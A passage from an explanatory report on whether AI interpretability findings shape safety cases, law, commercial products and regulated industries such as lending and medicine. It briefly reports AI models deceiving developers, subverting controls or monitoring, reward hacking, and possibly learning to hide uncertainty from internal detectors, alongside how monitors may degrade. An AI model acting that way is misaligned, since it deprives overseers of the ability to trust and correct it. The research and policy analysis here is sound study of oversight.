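- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning about subversion would be detected.

Apollo's staff are now assessing versions of these claims inside OpenAI. Interpretability could contribute most to the fourth, but Apollo connects that claim to the model's written reasoning staying legible. Legibility can weaken from one model to the next, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Its definition of monitorability allows for "other available evidence" besides actions and outputs.

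OpenAI has left some room for interpretability evidence. According to Mowshowitz, it describes its outside assessments, which include Goodfire's analysis of models' internals during training, as "complementing our safety cases". If written reasoning stops being informative, activations may be the best remaining support for Apollo's fourth claim, and OpenAI would then also face the 2024 sketch's problems of missing features and unproven alarms.

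## Has interpretability research influenced law and government policy?

Interpretability has influenced what governments fund more than what they require. The United States and Britain pay for research on it, mainly because officials worry that nobody can explain how advanced models work. The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York don't require developers to examine a model's activations. Lawmakers have also heard plainly false claims about interpretability, including one in 2023 that the industry had already solved the problem.

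### The claim that the black box was open

Lawmakers in Washington began discussing explainability soon after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023, MIT computer scientist Aleksander Mądry told a congressional panel that government should question companies about the purpose and explainability of their algorithms, according to MIT News. In June, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, called explainability perhaps the greatest challenge in AI. He wanted to require companies to show users, in simple terms, why a system gave an answer and where the answer came from.

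Congress never passed that requirement, and people who agreed with Schumer had different ideas of what it would mean. Capps, a software executive who quoted the speech in a statement to the Senate, argued that true transparency means tracing an answer to its source data. A company could do that without understanding its model's internal computation.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told lawmakers that there was no longer a problem. After President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 requiring some AI developers to report to the government, the firm sent him a letter of protest. The signatories included the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify, according to Press Herald.

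*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, quotes the letter's sentence on interpretability. The letter acknowledged that advocates of safety guidelines often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but said "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The site accompanies a book that argues against building superhuman AI, so it is hardly neutral, but the claim is also recorded elsewhere. In December, a partner at the firm told a Senate forum that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

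Andreessen Horowitz also made the claim to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. Its submission, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, is mostly a defence of open models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to use. The firm argued that university researchers could not afford to build such models themselves and that Western governments would fall behind China if they slowed AI down.

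Neither Casado nor the quoted sentence from the letter names the advances. The best-known result that autumn was the SAE study of a toy network that was tiny compared with any commercial model.

The conclusion would not have followed even if the claim had been true. Casado compared open models to open-source software, where thousands of people can check each line for flaws. People can't read a model's published parameters the way they read code, because nothing labels what each parameter does. Publishing the parameters helps outsiders experiment on the model, but it also lets anyone retrain it for a harmful purpose, however well researchers understood the original.

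Researchers objected quickly. Nanda wrote that almost any machine learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false". When people pressed Casado, he later conceded that it wasn't true. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter, said he hadn't proofread it, that the statement was clearly incorrect, and that he didn't care much about the issue. As far as the writers at If Anyone Builds It know, nobody corrected the record with either government. In August 2024, Axios' *Shedding light on AI's black box* still described scientists as only beginning to understand models' inner workings.

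The false claim seems to have had little effect. The Lords committee did move in the firm's general direction in February 2024, when it said that Britain was too focused on safety and warned that a few companies could come to control the market, according to Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024). But other witnesses could have persuaded the committee of both points, and neither depends on whether anyone can explain a model.

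In May 2024, the House of Commons science and technology committee called the black-box problem perhaps the most far-reaching challenge of AI, Wired-Gov reported. It concluded that if nobody can see a model's chain of reasoning, there must be stronger testing of its outputs. The committee therefore treated the weakness of interpretability as a reason to rely on black-box methods.

### Other uses of the research in lobbying

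Some supporters of open models made a better argument than a16z's. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* went to the US Commerce Department in March 2024, when officials were considering whether to restrict models with published parameters. The signatories cited Stephen Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which argues that auditors with access to a model's parameters and activations can test it with stronger attacks and interpret it more thoroughly. This argument contradicts a16z's claim, since a model that everybody already understood would not need such auditing.

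That July the department advised against immediate restrictions because it lacked evidence that open models had caused enough additional harm to justify them. Nothing links this decision to the research on audits, so the paper counts as reported.

Andreessen Horowitz has since backed a more careful version of the argument. The State of AI lists the firm among the signatories of a 2026 letter in favour of open models. The programmer Willison quotes the letter's claim that open models allow many researchers to examine a model's behaviour, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The claim is about who can do this work and doesn't depend on the work being finished.

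Some developers told governments that the problem was unsolved and urgent. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei called people's ignorance of how their own AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He told governments not to mandate the scans he hoped for, because he thought the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

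Amodei had a commercial interest in this too. Anthropic employs one of the largest interpretability teams, so such a disclosure rule would make it look good, and he wrote that the company would try to use interpretability to win customers in industries that need explanations. His restraint about mandates was still reasonable, because requiring a scan that nobody can carry out reliably would have produced paperwork or a false sense of security.

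Other critics thought that developers exaggerated how mysterious their models are. In June 2025, Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* argued that a model that behaves badly in a staged story is responding to text by generating similar text, a process people already understand. The article accepts that Amodei was right about the connections between neurons. The distinction is useful for lawmakers because a company can know enough about its training data and product design to be responsible for a harm, even if it can't explain any of the model's activations.

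### Public money

Interpretability's clearest success in government is a heading in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The law firm McDermott describes the plan as a set of nonbinding goals in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. According to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the plan applies mainly to the government itself. Three of the plan's actions concern interpretability, control and robustness: a new research programme, priority for these subjects in the national research strategy, and hackathons in which outside experts test AI systems.

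The plan justifies the actions on the grounds that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", as quoted by Breaking Defense, which makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The officials were responding to a lack of understanding that they could have recognised without any interpretability result, for example by watching a chatbot make things up.

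Interpretability researchers lobbied for the heading. Bau and Goodfire co-founder McGrath, with colleagues at Transluce and MIT, answered the government's call for ideas in *AI Action Plan RFI*. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, had proposed a larger federal effort, and it thought the plan's research agenda echoed earlier proposals. It had also wanted the government to favour interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes work. That would have given developers a commercial reason to do the research, but none of the plan's three actions on interpretability includes it.

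Lobbying of this kind probably helped to put the word in the plan, though many people in Washington had been asking for explainable AI since at least Schumer's speech. The research findings themselves seem to have mattered much less, since two unfavourable publications didn't keep interpretability out of the plan. Four months before it came out, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reported that plain probes beat SAEs. In May, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) called the returns from more than a decade of work "roughly nonexistent" and argued for shifting money elsewhere. Its examples included saliency maps that barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random numbers. The article isn't a neutral review, because it favours representation engineering, a rival approach that its writer had helped develop.

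Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", and that the administration had already removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body. The plan still includes interpretability because officials could justify it as a way to make weapons and intelligence systems dependable. The Institute for Law & AI expects all three actions to help with the security of the most advanced models as well.

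The new programme is AI Forge, run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA had funded this kind of work before through Explainable AI, a programme that ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to produce models whose decisions users could understand and trust to the right degree, without giving up much accuracy. Its results are best considered alongside those of the regulated industries that tried similar tools.

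DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda for the new programme, gives an unflattering official assessment of interpretability methods. Many show only correlations, such as that a feature mattered to an answer. Research that establishes causes has produced promising demonstrations, but operators can't yet use them. The methods "do not currently scale", because experts have to tailor each analysis by hand. Automating the explanations could make things worse by producing fluent but untrue accounts, a danger Anthropic also found in its activation verbalizer.

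DARPA based the agenda partly on a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The agenda sets five challenges under interpretability:

| Challenge | Does it depend on a model's internals? |
|---|---|
| Find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision and predict how they behave under stress | Yes |
| Trace failures that appear only after a long series of steps | No, DARPA specifies that researchers will have no access to internals |
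| Generate and check explanations automatically, for different users and kinds of data | Partly |
| Explain why an AI agent took a series of actions, including its planning and use of tools | Partly |
| Judge scientific work by AI systems that exceed human experts | Mostly not |

So not all of the money for "interpretability" will go to research on activations. The last challenge is closer to quality control for AI-written science. But some of the money for AI control could pay for white-box work, because DARPA's examples of AI control include steering a model's activations while it runs.

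The sums are modest. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities in June, describes several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects lasting up to a year. As a hypothetical example of the likely scale, if DARPA made six awards of $3 million a year and a third went to interpretability, the field would get $6 million a year. Access may matter more to universities than the grants, because DARPA wants the companies to let researchers use their most advanced models and large amounts of computing power. If that includes access to activations, researchers could test their methods on systems that outsiders have rarely been able to study.

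Britain has a broader fund of similar size. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from government, companies and philanthropists, and made interpretability one of several areas in which researchers could apply. The money also covers other fields, from game theory to AI control, so the total is weak evidence of how much the government is willing to spend on interpretability alone.

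Research findings shaped AI Forge's list of challenges, which DARPA built around the known weaknesses of current methods, so those findings count as used. But a decision about which interpretability projects to fund stays inside the field, so it fails Orgad and colleagues' test. The decision to have a programme at all came from the Action Plan, which started from the fact that models are opaque.

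### What the laws require

Legal duties would be stronger evidence of influence, because a company can't drop them when priorities change.

| Law | What it requires | How a finding from inside a model could matter |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Makers of high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring tools, must make them transparent enough for the businesses that use them to interpret the output | Explanation tools may help a business interpret a result |
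| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A business must give a person affected by certain decisions a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Input-attribution scores could supply part of the explanation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art | White-box tests would fall under the duty if they became part of the state of the art |
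| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents | Activations could be evidence that a model had deceived its developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers must publish safety protocols and report serious incidents | Much the same as in California |

None of these provisions obliges a developer to use a white-box method.

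Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to make AI understandable, but it only requires that the business using a system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. A score with a clear statement of its accuracy and known weaknesses might be enough. The European Commission's 2021 draft already contained nearly the same words, two years before sparse autoencoders produced readable features in a language model, so modern mechanistic interpretability can't have inspired it. Explainable AI was already a familiar idea, and it may well have encouraged the drafters to think such a duty was feasible. The experience of banks and hospitals, which had to explain their models earlier, would show whether it was feasible in practice.

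Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision goes against them, for example when they are refused a loan. The explanation has to cover the decision, including how staff used the AI's output. A description of the network's circuits would not help them, even if it were correct.

Article 55 is the provision most likely to bring interpretability into European law without an amendment, because its phrase "state of the art" changes in meaning as the field advances. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025. For now, the code gives examples of evaluation methods, such as benchmarks, red-teaming, experiments on how much a model helps a human user, and model organisms, and leaves the choice to the developer. The newer safeguards it suggests include ways of making a model's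 written reasoning transparent, and OpenAI has relied on such reasoning as evidence. A regulator could one day argue that a developer that skipped steered tests had fallen behind the state of the art, since Anthropic has published several. The developer could fairly reply that Anthropic's controls had problems.

The Act also lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means to evaluate it. A regulator could use that power for white-box work, though it would need people who could do it.

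California's law, signed in September 2025, resembles what Amodei asked for, except that it leaves out interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic had suggested to the state's advisers on frontier AI that companies disclose their safety practices. The law requires this disclosure, but companies don't have to say how they use interpretability, and they can comply fully without doing any. Many people besides Anthropic supported transparency rules, and the case for them doesn't depend on interpretability, so the law's text can't be credited to any finding from the field.

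The Californian law might still give white-box evidence legal weight through its definition of a critical safety incident. This includes a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Activations might help a company show that deception was deliberate, which is how Anthropic used them with early versions of Mythos Preview. The rule could also discourage companies from examining their models closely, because they may find something they have to report. This effect is probably small because the reporting threshold is high.

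In Congress, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go further than either state. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the bill, private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models continuously, report to the government at least twice a year, and be able to trigger a court case to block a release they thought too dangerous. These verifiers would have a reason to ask for a model's activations if they thought it was behaving well only because it recognised a test. The piece argues for licensing private verifiers partly because the tests they would need "don't exist yet". Amodei gave almost the same reason in 2025 for not requiring companies to scan their models.

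## Do companies that pay for interpretability act on what it finds?

One customer, the Japanese internet company Rakuten, has clearly acted on interpretability findings. It filters personal data out of messages to its AI agent with a detector it developed with Goodfire, the firm now analysing OpenAI's models during training. The other cases Goodfire cites to investors are scientific findings with no reported use so far and partnerships for which it gives no results. Nearly all of these accounts come from Goodfire's own publications, and the company has a commercial interest in them.

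### What is for sale

Goodfire started in 2024 with a plan to sell developers tools for inspecting and editing the inside of a language model. In its first funding announcement, Business Wire's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*, it compared the editing to brain surgery and said its methods could reduce the need for retraining and for trial and error with prompts. Its first platform, Ember, gave programmers direct access to a model's internal features. By February 2026 Goodfire was describing a "model design environment" for designing models deliberately and extracting scientific knowledge from them. By September it was selling Silico, in versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

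Investors have put about $207 million into the company over three announced rounds.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons and others |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed and others |
| February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital | Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt and others |

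The latest figures come from Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) cites the same announcement.

Funding reflects investors' expectations and does not show whether customers act on interpretability findings. When Anthropic invested in Goodfire, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). But Anthropic contributed only $1 million, or 2% of the round, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*.

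In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. IT之家's summary of the report says a senior OpenAI executive raised the idea of buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial deal. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers.

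The talks are good evidence that OpenAI wanted interpretability, because it had real failures to explain. They are weaker evidence that it wanted the existing product. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

Cammarata argues that neurons look like jumbles of unrelated concepts mostly because researchers have had bad tools and too little imagination. One of his examples, described in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, is a neuron in an image model that fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointy objects, since it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a snail. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early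 language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

At that sample size, chance could shift the estimate by only about four percentage points either way. It is less certain what should count as a meaning. Nanda also points out that researchers may understand only some of what a neuron does, and that it could play a different role in combination with others. Nobody yet knows whether the approach will work on the millions of neurons in the most capable models.

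Among smaller firms, Guide Labs builds language models designed to be interpretable from the start, and Martian sells software that chooses which language model should answer each request. Goodfire has named several customers and partners, so its record is easier to examine.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages before they reached outside model providers. It needed a detector that missed very little and ran cheaply on every message. The detector also had to learn from synthetic examples, because Rakuten did not want to train on its customers' personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which Rakuten employees helped write, describes how the two companies built it.

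Each message goes through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs alongside the one answering the user. For each token, the system takes the activations *h* from a middle layer and converts them into SAE features:

*z* = TopK(*W* *h*)

Here *W* is the SAE's encoding matrix, and TopK keeps the strongest entries and sets the rest to zero. A classifier then uses *z* to label the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these.

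The researchers also trained probes on the raw activations, without the SAE. The SAE probes held up better than these when the test moved from synthetic messages to real ones. This surprised the researchers, because Google DeepMind's comparison had suggested that raw-activation probes would do better on unfamiliar data. They suggest that the gap between their synthetic and real data may have been larger than in earlier studies, that their smaller SAE may have generalised better, and that labelling single tokens may differ from judging whole prompts. The SAE probes had no advantage on English alone, and many of Rakuten's messages were in Japanese, which Llama handles less well than English.

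The result may not carry over to similar tasks. In the podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell discuss why SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detection tasks, including finding personal data.

When the researchers prompted Llama to find the personal data itself, it scored 51% on F1, a measure that balances missed items against false alarms. The probe on its activations scored 96%. Larger models could match the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Goodfire's customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, puts the lower figure at 15 times.

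Fine-tuning was a stronger baseline. The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, for the same task. It matched the SAE probe at marking the exact boundaries of each item and beat it at catching at least half of each item. The second measure probably matters more here, because if the filter misses an address completely, the whole address goes to the outside provider.

Rakuten's design also loses the main computational saving that Google and Anthropic get from their probes, because it needs an extra model to produce the activations. Goodfire argues that once the extra model is running, a company can add many more probes with almost no extra computation and without affecting the existing ones. A fine-tuned filter would need more training for each new task, or a second model. The argument is reasonable for a company that expects to need many filters, but Goodfire reports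 only the one for personal data.

The customer story quotes nobody from Rakuten, so the closest thing to confirmation from the company is its employees' names on the research post. The 44 million monthly users in the story's title are users of all Rakuten's services in Japan, not of the AI agent.

The SAE results count as used because the comparison affected which kind of detector Rakuten installed. But Rakuten had already decided it needed a filter, and a fine-tuned model could have done the job about as well or better. Rakuten also can't learn how its own agent works from the detector, because it uses another model's activations to classify users' text.

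### Discoveries drawn from scientific models

Other customers want to know what a model has learned about the world. A model trained on large amounts of biological data may have found patterns that scientists haven't noticed, and interpretability tools might help extract them. Goodfire's first proof of concept was a study McGrath co-wrote on AlphaZero, a chess-playing system. The researchers extracted chess concepts that were new to people and taught them to a grandmaster. Orgad and colleagues place this work in their top category for both concreteness and validation.

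The biological claims are harder to assess. Goodfire says it identified a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) by reverse-engineering a model built by the company Prima Mente. The model deals with epigenetics, the chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. Goodfire calls the biomarker result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes).

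Goodfire's announcement does not mention whether Prima Mente has changed a diagnostic test, started a clinical study or revised its model because of the biomarkers. Nor does it mention whether an ordinary statistical analysis of the same patient data would have found them, which matters because researchers were looking for biomarkers long before they had foundation models. For now the finding counts as reported, though a new diagnostic test based on it would be much more valuable than most uses of interpretability inside AI companies.

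The Arc Institute, a research organisation, has at least commented in its own name. In Goodfire's 2025 funding announcement, its co-founder Patrick Hsu said that Goodfire's tools had allowed it to extract "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2, its DNA model, and that these concepts were accelerating its research. He does not name a concept or an experiment that followed from one. Biologists can also study such a model without examining its activations, for example by changing a DNA sequence and seeing how the prediction changes. So this finding also counts as reported.

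Goodfire also names the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. It says its work with scientific partners includes improving models and reducing confounders, which are accidental patterns that can make a prediction look better than it is. Finding a confounder would be a good reason to retrain a medical model or keep it out of patient care, but Goodfire gives no example of a partner doing either.

### Paying to change a model

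Goodfire's best-developed claim about changing a model is that it used interpretability during reinforcement learning to halve one model's hallucinations, which are false statements made with apparent confidence. This was Goodfire's own research. In its February announcement, the company names no customer that retrained or withdrew a model because of something Goodfire's tools found.

Anthropic deliberately keeps SAE features out of its training signals, which might give customers a reason to be cautious about this kind of training. If Goodfire's method rewards a model based on the model's internal signals, a buyer would need to check that the model had become more truthful and had not just learned to hide its uncertainty from the detector.

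OpenAI is now the customer most likely to provide a clear example. Under the agreement of 16 November, Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to monitor OpenAI's training runs for known risks and unexpected behaviour. IT之家 says the aim is to find problems that conventional monitoring could miss. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), published in September, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that can detect it in real time. It opens with the Hugging Face attack as an example, so Goodfire was already working on a problem that OpenAI needed to solve.

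OpenAI probably wants this help for its own sake, since giving an Anthropic-backed company access to some of its most sensitive systems would be an odd choice if it only wanted good publicity. Outside pressure may also have contributed. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, and that it made the announcement in the week California sued it over safety.

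It is too early to judge the agreement. Useful evidence would be a training run that OpenAI paused, repaired or abandoned after a warning from Goodfire, along with an account of whether OpenAI's existing monitors had raised the same warning.

### How much demand there is

In its 2024 announcement, Goodfire cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence of unintended model behaviour. These problems are a reason to want better models and testing, but not necessarily interpretability.

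Many more organisations seem to use ordinary tools for running and testing AI than use interpretability tools. TrustList's *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith* reports the software company LangChain's claim that more than 7,000 organisations run, test or govern AI agents on its LangSmith platform. Goodfire has publicly named only a handful of customers and partners. The comparison is rough because LangSmith does more than testing, the 7,000 figure comes from the vendor, and Goodfire says it works "deeply and selectively" with those it takes on. Even so, investors valued Goodfire at more than 40% as much as LangChain, which suggests they were paying more for interpretability's potential than for its current customers.

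Companies seldom announce that they rejected a tool, so there is little direct evidence about buyers who chose something simpler. Orgad and colleagues write that people outside the field often lack the expertise to use interpretability methods and rarely adopt them when simpler alternatives exist. In the Rakuten study, Goodfire's researchers ask why anyone would choose a probe over a fine-tuned model and answer, "For some contexts, you shouldn't!"

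Another obstacle is that a business using Claude or GPT through an online service normally can't see the model's parameters or activations. It can add a separate open model to screen the text, as Rakuten did, but it can't use interpretability methods to find or repair a fault in the model it is paying for. The likely buyers for that work are AI developers and companies that run open models themselves, which may be why Goodfire preferred selling to several developers over belonging to one.

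## What happened where regulated industries had to explain their models?

Lenders, hospitals and insurers have had legal or professional reasons to explain their models for decades, but there are few documented cases of an explanation changing a model or keeping one out of use. In the best-known case, from the 1990s, medical researchers decided not to use their most accurate model on patients after finding a dangerous pattern in a simpler model. In later studies, showing doctors an explanation alongside an AI's advice has often made little difference to their decisions.

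### The pneumonia model that trusted asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs. On another dataset the gap was only about 0.02.

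The researchers also tried a less accurate program that produced rules people could read. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) points out that asthmatic patients also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

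The team could have repaired a network that had learned this by removing asthma from its inputs, retraining it without asthmatic patients, or relabeling those patients as deaths. They rejected the network anyway, because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. It might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, for example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma but let them correct it by changing one weight.

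This finding was probably decisive, since the networks had been strong candidates for a clinical trial. But the team found the pattern by reading a different model. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the networks had "certainly" learned it too, while Caruana wrote "probably" in his 2017 slides. The team could have checked without access to the networks' internals by comparing their predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. The readable rules were useful because they led the researchers to ask about asthma. The account also comes from someone who worked on the project and now campaigns for readable models.

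Later work supports the team's caution. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained a readable model of the form

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is whether the patient dies, and *g* turns the predicted probability into a risk score. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one input, which a doctor can view as a graph, and the last sum covers a few pairs of inputs. A patient with a 10% risk of death has a score of about −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to that score, which raises the risk to about 23% or more.

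The readable model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a more opaque method. It learned the asthma pattern, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. Nobody noticed the last two patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had not produced rules about them. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, says the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern and another about heart disease.

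A doctor can delete or redraw a bad curve in such a model. Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating the new patterns but don't report that any hospital changed its practice, so those findings count as reported. Whether a curve is bad depends on who is using it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, since asthmatic patients do die less often under existing care. Hospitals need to repair it before using it to choose treatment.

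### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have a more explicit duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons, in a letter called an adverse-action notice. Telling people that their score was too low isn't enough. According to the official commentary on the rules, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

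With a simple scorecard, the lender can see where the applicant lost points. With a more complex model, it needs a way to divide the score among the inputs, and SHAP is a common choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender approves anyone who scores at least 670. An applicant with high card balances and a short credit history scores 600, while an applicant with typical values for both scores 700. The lender runs the model on each combination of the first applicant's values and the typical ones.

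| Inputs set to the applicant's own values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 700 |
| Card balances only | 660 |
| Credit history only | 680 |
| Both | 600 |

If the lender considers the balances first, they lower the applicant's score by 40 points (700 to 660). If it considers them after the credit history, they lower it by 80 (680 to 600). SHAP averages the two and attributes 60 points to the balances. For credit history, it averages 20 and 60 to get 40. The two averages add up to the full gap of 100 points, and the notice would list card balances first.

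The applicant may care more about what to change. Lowering the balances to the typical level would raise the score to 680, enough for approval, but a typical credit history alone would raise it only to 660. The SHAP scores of 60 and 40 don't show this. Orgad and colleagues describe a separate line of research that judges explanations by whether they help people get a different result, for example by increasing their income before they reapply.

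In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an Austrian woman had a right to an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit assessment had used her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month because the assessment, by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, rated her as a poor risk. The court said the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh them against her rights. The ruling does not require the agency to change its model.

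SHAP scores also depend on what counts as typical. The American commentary lets lenders compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. A second invented model deducts 2 points for each percentage point of the credit limit in use and adds 5 for each year of credit history. An applicant uses 60% of the limit and has 4 years of history.

| Comparison group | Limit used | History | Points lost on balances | Points lost on history | Main reason |
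|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45% | 12 years | 30 | 40 | Short history |
| Those who only just passed | 35% | 10 years | 50 | 30 | High balances |

For a model that just adds up its inputs, SHAP gives exactly these numbers. The lender could therefore send either of two accurate notices that give different main reasons. Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular explanation methods also often disagree with each other about the same prediction, and that practitioners tend to choose between them by ad hoc rules of thumb.

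No lender or regulator seems to have published a case in which the reasons lenders must give for credit decisions led to a change in a model. The law doesn't require such a change, since a lender complies by reporting its reasons accurately, even if they are poor ones. Lenders probably do use SHAP to catch faults before launch, such as a score that falls as income rises, but they have little reason to announce it. In a 2020 study of how organisations use explanations, Bhatt and colleagues found that most were for engineers debugging their own models, not for the people affected. The duty to give reasons may have had more influence on which models lenders choose, since it gives them an incentive to prefer models whose decisions are easy to explain.

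American insurers have less to explain. An insurer that charges more because of a customer's credit report must tell the customer and name the agency that supplied the report. Courts have also handled cases about insurers' algorithms without needing to know how the algorithms work. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let part of a lawsuit proceed over UnitedHealth's use of a program called nH Predict. The families suing say the company used it to cut off care for elderly patients, which UnitedHealth denies. The surviving claims depend on whether the company broke a promise that medical staff would make these decisions, which cannot be determined from a SHAP score.

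### Doctors given explanations of bad advice

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This assumes that clinicians will reject the AI's advice if they see a bad reason for it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the assumption in a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were 73.0% accurate on the two cases without AI advice. Six other cases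 came with an AI's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. About half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
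|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps could make the harm worse or undo more than half of it.

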